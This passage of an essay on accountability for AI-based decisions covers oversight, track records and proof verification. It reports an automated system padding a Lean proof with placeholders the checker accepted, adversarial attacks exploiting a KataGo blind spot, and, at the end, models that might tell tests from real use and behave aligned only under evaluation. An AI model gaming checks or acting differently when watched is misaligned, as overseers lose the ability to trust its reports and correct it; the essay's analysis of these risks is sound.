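Scientists delegate to one another too. Koskinen's *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (2023) describes research teams in which no member could vouch for the whole result or even check a colleague's part. Many philosophers think this is acceptable because the colleague is a person who can take responsibility, and because training, peer review and record-keeping give others a chance to catch mistakes. Scientists can likewise rely on an instrument they don't understand if someone trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen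 argues that essentially opaque AI systems break this arrangement because nobody understands them in the required way. A legislator might ask a scientist, who asks the engineer, who can only say that the system has done well in tests. The engineer can take responsibility for the tests, but scientists have expected more than that of each other.

Forums can also wait for complaints. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made this argument in 1984 to explain why the US Congress seemed to neglect oversight of government agencies. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's work in search of problems, from "fire alarms", in which it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge decisions and seek a remedy. They argued that Congress mostly preferred fire alarms and had good reason to, because patrols waste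 time on harmless decisions and miss many harmful ones, while people with a grievance will look for violations at their own expense.

The Arkansas case shows how well complaints can work to expose errors in software. People whose hours of care had fallen complained, and legal aid lawyers sued. According to The Verge, it emerged that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly, an error that affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The recipients could not have found that error by inspecting the algorithm, and knew only that their care was worse than the year before.

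But people raise the alarm only about harms they notice. Someone who applied for care for the first time and received too little would have had no earlier figure to compare it with. If a patient dies because a system ranked the wrong treatment first, probably nobody will ever be able to tell that this was the cause. Even when someone does raise the alarm, the forum learns only where to look, and somebody still has to examine the software.

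### When showing the reasoning backfires

An expert who must justify a decision to people who cannot assess it may choose whatever will sound right to them. O'Neill warned that people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat modeled a related problem among experts who want to appear competent.

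In a simplified example with invented numbers, an adviser must recommend policy A or policy B, and everyone knows that A is right 70% of the time. Half of all advisers are able, and their evidence always points to the right policy. The other half's evidence is no better than a coin toss. An adviser doesn't know which kind she is. If everybody followed the evidence, able advisers would recommend A 70% of the time and the others 50% of the time, so recommending A would be a mild sign of ability. An employer who saw only the recommendation would put the chance that the adviser was able at 58% if she recommended A and 38% if she recommended B.

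Now suppose her evidence points to B. B is then the better choice with a probability of 56%, but she will look more able if she says A. If all advisers say A whatever their evidence, the employer gets worse advice and learns nothing about which advisers are good. If the employer instead saw only whether the policy worked, each adviser would do best to follow her evidence. In Prat's terms, observing the consequences of an expert's action can help, while observing the action itself can hurt.

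Prat's model concerns visible actions, but visible reasons could have the same effect, since an expert can also choose the explanation people would expect from an able person. A Go player whose pay depended on what the commentators thought during the game would have had a strong reason not to play AlphaGo's move 37. An AI system has no career to protect, but developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which may reward explanations that match what the raters expected.

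Forums need not stop asking, however. Prat later studied the committee that sets US interest rates, with Stephen Hansen and Michael McMahon. In 1993 its members learned that near-verbatim records of their meetings existed and that the public would eventually read them. The researchers found signs of more conformity afterwards, but also of more careful preparation, and their estimates suggested that the preparation mattered more.

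In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability and found that its effect depends on the audience. People think most self-critically when they know in advance that they must explain themselves to listeners whose opinions they can't guess, who care about how they reached the decision, and who are reasonably well informed. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their positions towards it. So even the benefit of merely having to give reasons seems to depend partly on a competent listener.

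### What a novice can go on

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could justifiably believe one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman suggested five similar kinds of evidence about experts: how well they argue against each other, whether other experts agree with them, how people qualified to judge expertise rate them, what interests and biases they have, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that these are good signs of expertise, but that reading them properly takes expertise. These signs are even harder to read when the expert is an AI system that no human can match.

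The first kind of evidence is argument: a novice may be able to see that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Levy points out that this mostly reveals debating skill, and that a well-prepared industry spokesman can debate better than a real scientist. Language models weaken this evidence further because they can produce a fluent rebuttal in defense of almost any position. If no human can match the system, perhaps only another AI will raise the objection that matters.

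Agreement is evidence for a claim only if it is independent. Goldman considers followers who would agree with their guru whatever he said. A person's agreement supports a claim to the extent that they would be more likely to agree if it were true than if it were false, and these followers are equally likely to agree either way. Getting the same answer from a hundred runs of one model has a similar weakness, because a mistake the model makes consistently will appear in every run. Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence, but those models have learned from much of the same text. Levy adds that scientists properly rely on one another, and that an outsider can't easily tell healthy reliance from herding.

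Human experts get degrees and licences after other experts examine them. Nobody can examine an AI system in quite the same way if it has no human peer. Evaluators can still report how it was trained, how it did on questions with known answers, and what happened when they tried to make it fail. This is evidence about the system in general, but weaker evidence about a conclusion harder than anything on the test. The novice also has to trust the evaluators, who may work for the developer or depend on it for access. For this reason, *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), an essay on mathematics and American policy, recommends public institutions with their own access to models.

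Evidence about interests still works well for judging the people involved, because a novice can find out who sells the system and who profits if a court accepts its conclusion. The system itself is harder to judge, because it has no past employers to look up, and training may have given it tendencies that its developers never intended. Track records probably still work best when everyone can eventually see the outcome, as when an eclipse occurs on the predicted day.

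### Evidence that the agent does not control

The system's own arguments are the weakest evidence in this comparison. Outcomes and facts about who is selling the system are stronger evidence because other people can observe and record them. This suggests that a forum needs some evidence of the reasons' quality that the agent does not control, which is a weaker requirement than being able to assess the reasons.

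Central banks meet this requirement. Few legislators could assess a bank's forecasting models, but a separate statistical office usually measures inflation. If the bank produced the inflation figures itself, its minutes, its testimony and the case for reappointing its governor could all depend on the bank's own unverified claims. Rost's three checks could then all fail at once, even though everyone involved was human.

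The checking of a recent mathematical proof shows how much the control of evidence matters. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Park, nine mathematicians published a paper the same day that verified the argument and put it into language their colleagues could use. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the field's most prestigious journal without hesitation. They must have seen the proof before the announcement, so OpenAI probably influenced who looked at it first. But it did not control their conclusions, and anyone else with the training could read their paper and object. A legislator who couldn't follow the proof would therefore still have good evidence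 that the result was right.

Park also describes a research team that had an automated system translate the same disproof into the proof-checking language Lean. Lean's libraries lacked some of the number theory the argument needs, so the system filled the gap with placeholders. The checking software accepted them, although they proved nothing. The legislator might have been told that software had checked every step, which sounds more impressive than the opinion of nine professors. By writing the placeholders, the system determined what the software would check, even though it did not control the software itself.

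The result was sound in both cases, but only the mathematicians' paper gave an outsider a reason to believe it. Still, someone had to read the Lean code and see that parts of it were empty to tell the two checks apart. The legislator doesn't need that skill, as long as someone who has it reports to her and is independent of the company whose system is being examined.

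## What is missing when we know that an AI is right but not why?

A legislator who hears from nine independent mathematicians that an AI's proof is sound knows the result is true. If someone asks her why, she can only say the mathematicians checked it. Most people know most of science this way, and it does them little harm. But she could not defend the result against a clever objection, or say whether a slightly different claim would also hold.

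In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes what is missing when someone knows that a claim is right but not why. She treats understanding why as a set of abilities. Someone who has them can follow another person's explanation and give a correct one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and identify the reasons for the conclusion, including in a new case that is similar but not identical. These abilities come in degrees, so people often understand a thing only partly. A person can even know the right reason because an expert has told her, and still be unable to use it.

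### Questions about a reservoir

Suppose an AI system monitors dams for a water authority, and in a dry August it orders the authority to empty a reservoir within ten days. The system is right, because water seeping under the dam has begun to carry soil away, a common cause of failure in earth dams. The director obeys, farmers lose their irrigation, and the local council calls her in to explain. How well she can answer the council depends on how much she understands about why the order was right.

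| The council asks | If she knows only that the system is right | If an engineer has also told her the reason | If she understands the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you trust the system? | She cites its results at other dams and the tests it passed | She gives the same answer | She gives the same answer |
| Why empty the reservoir? | She can only repeat that the system was right | She says that water is carrying soil out from under the dam | She adds that this hollows out a channel, which can grow until the dam collapses |
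| Would half-empty have been enough? | She doesn't know | She doesn't know | She explains that a lower level pushes less water through, and estimates how low would have been safe |
| Should you empty the reservoir upstream too? | She would have to ask the system | She would have to ask the system | She wants to know what that dam stands on and whether the water seeping from it is cloudy |
| What would have changed your mind? | News that the system had raised false alarms elsewhere | The same news, or word from the engineer that the reason was mistaken | Clear seepage, or a faulty gauge |

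A director who knows only that the AI is right can answer the question about trust well. A director who has memorised the engineer's sentence explaining why sounds much better informed, but only until the council asks something the sentence doesn't cover.

The director could keep the system open on her phone and pass every question on to it. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Weinreich (2026) compares people who do this with a novice who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of a win and a loss, or two draws, but the win would not be evidence of skill. Councillors who questioned such a director would learn only what they could have learned from the system directly, and not whether anyone at the authority could have caught a mistake. If the system had mixed up the readings from two dams, a director who only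 passed on its answers would have emptied the wrong reservoir, while one who understood the reason for the decision might have noticed that the seepage at this dam was clear.

### A theorem that everyone believed and nobody could read

Mathematicians have argued about knowledge without understanding since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand particular arrangements of countries. The computer then showed that if it contained any of them, an even smaller map would also need five colours. That is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours.

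Anyone could rerun the program, but Enayat (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that no individual could realistically go through its cases as one reads a proof. Ludwig Wittgenstein had held that a proof must be surveyable. Enayat explains that Wittgenstein meant people must be able to recognise it and reproduce it as the same proof, not that it must be short or easy.

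The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour proof could not be surveyed, and that mathematicians who accepted it were changing what they meant by a proof by admitting the result of an experiment on a machine. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Later Simon announces results whose proofs he says are too long to print but which he has checked himself. He has an excellent reputation, so the others start to use "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. People have better evidence about computers than the Martians have about Simon, but that evidence comes from engineering and physics.

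Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied a year later that ordinary proofs had always relied on such evidence. Anyone who does a long calculation on paper has to trust that she has copied the figures correctly and not lost her place. This seems right, so the four-colour proof was less of a break with the past than Tymoczko supposed. But their reply only addresses whether we can be certain of the theorem. Mathematicians have since verified the whole theorem formally with proof assistants, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts, and people still want to know why four colours are enough for any flat map.

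In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medalist William Thurston wrote that he thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". In his view, mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, which a list of true statements doesn't do.

The number theorist Kevin Buzzard had been leading a project since 2024 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean when Anthropic's AI agents did it in eleven days, with 13 million lines of code. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Experts had understood why the theorem is true since the 1990s. A computer had also checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but McBurnett quotes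 Buzzard as saying of that result that "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Is an unreadable proof still a proof?

Some philosophers think a checked formal derivation is all the justification a mathematical claim needs. Jeremy Avigad wrote in 2021 that a formal derivation suffices, and that judging an ordinary proof correct is in effect judging that such a derivation exists. If so, the Riemann hypothesis is now better justified than most textbook results.

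Certainty is also enough for many purposes. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a quick test for whether a number is prime, and showed that it is always correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. The new proof covers the part of the hypothesis that Miller's test needs, so programmers can now rely on the test without understanding the proof.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem illustrates why correctness is not necessary. It was found to have a fatal gap eleven years later, but Appel and Haken built on its ideas when they proved the theorem. To show that correctness is not sufficient, Weatherall and Wolfson cite a thought experiment by Yehuda Rav, who imagined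 a machine that tells mathematicians whether any statement is true. Mathematicians would have all the answers but would stop inventing the methods and concepts that come from searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson are discussing everything that proofs do for mathematicians, whereas Avigad is mainly discussing justification, and they concede that the two positions may be compatible.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede disagree with Avigad more directly. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), they argue that people must be able to grasp a proof and share it, and that it should give them insight. This matters, they say, because proofs free mathematicians from having to take anyone's word. Mathematicians rely on one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. Someone who can't read a proof has to trust whoever or whatever checked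 it.

"Empty" is too strong for a result that makes Miller's test safe. It would also be odd if the Riemann argument were not a proof in November but became one as people learned to read it, even though no line had changed. But De Toffoli and Duede have identified a difference that matters for accountability, whatever one calls a proof. Anyone with the training can challenge any step of an argument that people can follow, but when nobody can follow it, people can challenge only the checking.

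### From a first proof to a textbook

Terence Tao thinks mathematicians confused several goals because these used to go together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution, taught it to students and left behind a technique that others could use. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) separates five stages. Somebody generates a proof, somebody verifies it, and somebody writes it up clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it by working through it and using it in their own research. In the last and slowest stage, which Tao calls canonicalization, they fit the result into the standard theory of the field and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof".

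AI has sped up generation and verification far more than the later stages, so Tao expects finished proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them. By August 2026 this was already happening on a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. It held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, but experts had not volunteered to vouch for a good number of them. In several cases the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to check them.

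Better writing may not be enough. Tao says that AI systems often spend too long on trivial steps and too little time on interesting ones, and he also worries about text that is too smooth. When human authors find a step difficult, their writing tends to show it, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought. In Hills's terms, a reader might follow every line of a polished AI proof and be no better at giving an explanation or handling the next case.

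AI systems may also explain things differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs in which earlier results they cited, and they were more likely to diverge from the human proofs when the proof was more complex.

Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, doubts that digesting a proof can replace discovering it. On this view, mathematicians come to understand an argument by writing it themselves. Weinreich's best example is the Jacobian conjecture, which claimed that certain functions that can be undone near every point can also be undone as a whole. In the summer of 2026 an AI model called Fable found a counterexample. It is easy to check by hand, but it is much harder to see where it came from. Tao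 posted an explanation of the ideas behind it and disclosed that he had got them from an AI.

The example shows that people can check a short result completely and still not understand it, but it is less clear that Tao's readers failed to understand anything. Hills's abilities are things people can do, however they learned to do them. Students come to understand theorems from explanations in textbooks. If Tao's readers can now say what makes the counterexample work, and perhaps construct another, they understand it, even though an AI supplied the explanation.

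### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Nobody thinks the programmer who relies on Miller's test has behaved badly, but many people feel differently about someone who relies on others to tell her what is right. In one of Hills's examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking about it further, she asks a friend whose judgement is usually good. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

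Hills calls it "unacceptable" for adults who can think about moral questions to refuse to do so. *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem* (Routley, 2024) explains that, for Hills, people need moral understanding to be virtuous and to deserve moral credit for their actions. If giving up meat is right and Eleanor does it only because her friend told her to, she has done the right thing without responding to what makes it right. Sarah McGrath finds such deference off-putting and thinks this reaction is a puzzle for anyone who believes in moral facts. If there are such facts, some people presumably know them better than others, and asking them should be no stranger than asking a geographer about rivers.

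Others deny that anything is distinctively wrong with moral deference. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents, who are richer, to pay more towards the wedding. They ask a friend because their own interests might sway them, which seems sensible. Some people are also better at noticing unfairness than others, much as some doctors are better at reading X-rays.

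Sliwa thinks the disturbing cases bother us for other reasons. A man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit. He is alarming because he doesn't know the answer, but given that he doesn't, he is right to ask. Eleanor's mistake is to settle a controversial question by asking one person, when an equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. She would make the same mistake if she asked one of several quarrelling experts whether her Monet was genuine. Susan takes every hard decision to her mother so that she can blame her mother if it goes wrong.

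In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch defends deference by appealing to the risk of harm to others. In one example, a man must decide whether to support a war. He knows that he tends to find wars justified when they start and to regret it later, and that a friend has usually judged them better. If he ignores the friend in order to exercise his own moral judgement, he puts his moral development ahead of other people's lives. Enoch grants that someone who defers is missing something valuable. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that this makes deference less than ideal but not bad, since ignoring reliable advice doesn't give a person any understanding.

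An official doesn't have to choose between Hills and Enoch, because the public cares much more about whether she treats people rightly than about whether she deserves moral credit for it. But Sliwa's and Enoch's arguments both depend on having good reason to think the adviser is a better judge, which is hard to establish for an AI. Everyone can eventually see whether a dam held, but answers about the worth of a harvest can't be scored in the same way, because people who disagree about the answers will also disagree about the scores. Susan's motive is also a temptation in public office, where a system that takes the blame is useful even if its advice is poor.

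The order to empty the reservoir contained a prediction that the dam might fail and a judgement that this risk outweighed the loss of a season's crops. As with the care hours in Arkansas, only the prediction can be taken on trust. The director can defend the judgement herself without knowing any engineering, as long as the system gives her the probability of each loss.

Sliwa later argued, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that Hills overstates the importance of explanation. On this account, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, which people gain partly through experience. An experienced nurse may see at once that a patient is being bullied by his family but struggle to say how she knows. She may well understand the situation, but a forum that has to judge her decision still needs her or someone else to state the reasons for it.

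### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even on matters of fact, philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons once they know a better judge's answer. Linda Zagzebski argued in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the authority's word should replace those reasons. Her argument, which borrows from Raz's account of political authority, is based on track records. Suppose that a system answers a yes-or-no question about scans correctly 95 times in 100, that a doctor does so 70 times, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32 of every 100 scans, and the system will be right about 28 or 29 of those. The doctor will get 95 right if she always accepts the system's answer, but only 82 or 83 if she keeps her own answer in a random half of the disagreements.

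Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the doctor should treat the system's answer as weighty evidence alongside her own reasons. A system can miss things, and its track record may lead people to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Suppose that in three of the 32 disagreements the doctor knows of an operation missing from the patient's record, and that she is right in two of the three. If she overrides the system only in those three cases, she gets 96 right.

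On Lange's view, people should still defer most of the time. They should hold back if the question lies outside what the system has proved good at, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. Zagzebski's followers can accept most of these exceptions, because an authority's word was never supposed to replace doubts about its reliability. The real disagreement is over the last exception, which people need some understanding of the subject to use. The doctor, for example, has to know that an old operation can change how a scan looks. A person with no grasp of the subject will rarely notice that the system has missed something, so for her the two views are nearly the same in practice. Lange also worries that experts who stop using their own reasons will lose the skill, so the doctor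 too could end up rarely noticing what the system has missed.

In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario and colleagues (2024) reject the comparison between AI systems and human experts because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. They argue that a person who makes such a system properly her own can form a hybrid with it that counts as an expert, and that we should ask whether to trust this hybrid rather than the AI system alone.

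That argument was more persuasive about systems that label scans than it is about current language models. Claude did much of the work on the Riemann proof, and AI systems helped to write the guides to it. By the criteria on Hills's list, that looks a good deal like understanding, so anyone who denies it has to say what else understanding involves. But whether the system understands makes little difference to the council. If the system understands why the reservoir had to go and the director doesn't, the hybrid may be an expert on dams, but the director still has to appear before the council without that expertise.

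### What the director can still answer for

A director who knows that the AI was right but not why can't do much to help the council decide whether she had to empty this reservoir, which is what the farmers came to ask. If a councillor suspects that lowering the water by half would have been enough, the questioning stops there unless someone else can answer. The farmers can challenge the system's general record but not the reasons for this order. The director would probably have carried out a mistaken order just as readily, so she deserves little credit for this one being correct.

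Much of what she did still depended on her own judgement. She chose to rely on the system, to act that week without waiting for a second opinion, and to put the town ahead of the harvest. She can give first-order reasons for all of these choices, and the council can find them inadequate. If she never asked how the system had been tested, she was negligent even though the dam really was failing.

The person who understands a decision also doesn't have to be the one who made it. Weinreich proposes letting any mathematician claim part-ownership of a paper, even after publication, if they show the command of it that people expect from its author. A water authority could similarly have one of its engineers study the order until he could defend it. If that took a month, it would be too late for this year's crops, but he could still tell the council whether to empty the reservoir upstream.

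## Can a track record take the place of reasons?

When the council asked the water authority's director why she had trusted the system, she could point to its results at other dams, which is a proper answer. Track records were also among the most useful of Goldman's five kinds of evidence for a novice, because people can check whether a prediction came true without following the reasoning behind it. If the record is good enough, perhaps the council does not need to hear about water seeping under a dam.

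The farmers would probably reply that they had asked about their own reservoir, which depends on an old earth dam in a drought. Suppose the system has judged 10,000 dams without a mistake, including concrete and earth dams in wet and dry years. The director can look up how it did with old earth dams in droughts, but there may have been only 60 of those. Narrowing the record to more similar cases leaves fewer results, and no past case exactly matches this dam this August. So the record can show that relying on the system was reasonable, but not why the system gave this order.

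### Obeying without understanding

The best philosophical case for accepting a record instead of reasons is probably Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates this with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The members have reasons to want a well-run marina, and the board can judge better than any of them what this requires. A member therefore does better to obey the ban than to judge each slide for herself, even if she doesn't know why the board imposed it.

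The theory does not cover matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide badly, such as whom to marry. Raz also insisted that people must be able to find out whether an authority qualifies, because otherwise their belief in it is "haphazard". The members can see how many accidents the marina has had even though they can't follow the board's deliberations.

If the system judges dams better than anyone at the water authority, Raz's theory suggests that the director was right to obey it. But the theory is about when people ought to obey, and the council wants the director to explain herself. Litigants have to obey a court's judgment even if they disagree with it, but judges still have to give reasons, partly so that a higher court can find their mistakes. Similarly, a good track record can justify following a system, but it doesn't determine what the system's users owe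 to the people affected.

### What a spotless record proves

Suppose a system has handled *n* cases without a failure. If every case has the same chance of failure, *p*, and no outcome affects another, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were as high as 3/*n*, that chance would be only about 5%. So after *n* cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The last column of this table applies the result to a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day.

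| Cases without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | Up to 50 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1 a day |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 3,300 | About 2 a week |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | About 1 every three years |

The director's 10,000 clean cases show that the system fails on fewer than one dam in 3,300, but for dams like the farmers', she can say only that it fails on fewer than one in 20. Both figures are too optimistic if the cases are not independent. For example, 10,000 daily readings from one sound dam are closer to a single test than to 10,000 tests.

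In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied this kind of arithmetic to software whose failure could kill people. The target most often quoted for passenger aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure within 30 years. If all we know about a program is that it has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so it has an even chance of lasting as long again. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 110,000 years. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that the program will last another million is about 0.1%.

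Engineers can justify more confidence than testing alone would support if they have good grounds for confidence before it starts. But Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure, and will test for only 1,000, must believe in roughly those odds before testing. In other branches of engineering, such confidence comes from simple designs, small changes to earlier products and a well-understood theory of how they behave. People mostly lack these grounds for confidence in an opaque AI system. A track record is therefore weakest as a substitute for understanding when the feared failure is rare and disastrous.

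The developer's history doesn't help much either. If a way of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A company whose last ten models were all safe would still have a one in twelve chance of failing with the eleventh. Even a repair puts part of the record in doubt, because it may introduce a new fault. It takes another long run without failures to show that it hasn't, and AI companies replace or update their models every few months.

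In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) still maintain that nobody can demonstrate such extreme reliability in advance. They accept that some aircraft software seems to have achieved it, but people learned this only after flying with it for decades. They also describe the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. Because a separate hard-wired system backed it up, it had a more modest target of working at least 999 times in 1,000, and engineers eventually showed by testing that it did. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 trials without a failure would have been enough for 95% confidence. Designers who provide a backup can thus reduce the reliability they need to demonstrate from a track record.

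### Who keeps the score

A track record is worthless if it is misleading, and a vendor can make it so by choosing easy cases or a flattering definition of success. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis. The company had reported that the tool would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and found that it did so only 63% of the time. It missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

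The best protection is to make predictors commit before anyone knows the answer, and to have somebody else score them. Hurricane forecasting comes close. Every six hours during a storm, the US National Hurricane Center publishes where it expects the storm to be over the next five days. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Forecast Verification Report* how the Center's staff compare these forecasts with the storm's actual path after the season ends. The staff also score a crude model based only on how storms usually move and how this one has been moving. If the crude model misses by 100 miles and a forecaster by 40, the forecaster's skill is 60%. An easy season doesn't inflate this figure, because the crude model's errors shrink too. The Center scores its own forecasts, but anyone with satellite pictures can check where the storm went.

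In 2025 Google DeepMind's AI model slightly beat the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of where Atlantic storms would go over the next three days. The model was again the most accurate in 2026, up to early September (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). It also gave the best forecasts of storm strength for most periods in 2025 (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026). But Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official forecasts were better than the models at predicting when a storm would strengthen rapidly. Such storms are the most likely to catch a town unprepared, so a good average can hide the failures that people most need to know about.

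Longer-range forecasts are harder, and fewer systems have earned trust in making them. Since August 2025, ECMWF, the European weather centre, has run a public competition in which more than 45 teams have used AI to forecast the weather three and four weeks ahead. On the scale in ECMWF's *Evaluation System*, 1 is a perfect forecast, 0 is no better than assuming the usual range of weather for the time of year, and a negative score is worse. The organisers publish new scores every week. More teams scored above zero as the year went on, which means that some sophisticated models had earlier been no better than assuming the usual range.

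Biologists have run a blind test called CASP every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams predict each protein's shape from only its sequence of building blocks. Assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results without knowing which team made which. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, where about 90 is comparable to laboratory accuracy. Biologists largely accepted the result, although nobody could trace how the network arrived at a particular shape. They also learned not to extend that trust too far, because in the 2024 round predictions for RNA and DNA were generally poor, and the best came from teams with human experts.

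Forecasting tournaments produce track records in politics and economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks AI systems and people to forecast future events. It scores them by the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that the models would catch up in late 2026.

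A water authority could similarly ask the vendor to file its predictions with an outside body before inspectors opened up the dams. The director could then show the council figures that the vendor had no chance to adjust.

### A blind spot in Go

An accurate track record can still mislead people if someone wants the system to fail. Go programs had been beating the best human players for years when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Their program builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's surrounding stones. KataGo has many chances to escape but doesn't respond until it is too late.

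The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. Yet the same program loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But when they retrained the attacker, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, it won 92% of games. They also trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. A newly trained attacker beat the final defender in 81% of games, though in only 4% when the defender looked much further ahead. They then built a Go program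 on a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker. The defences made attacks harder, but none made a program as robust as a human player.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. KataGo had played a vast number of games, but hardly any against opponents who played like this, and an opponent can choose which position comes next. Officials who use AI to screen applications face the same problem. If scholars had learned which words made ChatGPT flag a grant, they could have reworded their proposals, and its accuracy on earlier proposals would have been a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones. First-order reasons are more useful here, because an amateur who understands what keeps a group of stones alive can recognize the danger in a position she has never seen.

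### New conditions and known tests

New cases can differ from past ones even when nobody is hostile. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in another. A system that has worked perfectly at a dam through ten rainy years has hardly any record for droughts, when the dam's clay can dry out and crack.

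A system can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The test measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

An AI model might do something similar without anyone planning it. Rost mentions that a model could appear to share its developers' goals during evaluation and pursue others afterwards. To do so, it would have to tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to identify which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models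 are probably better at this.

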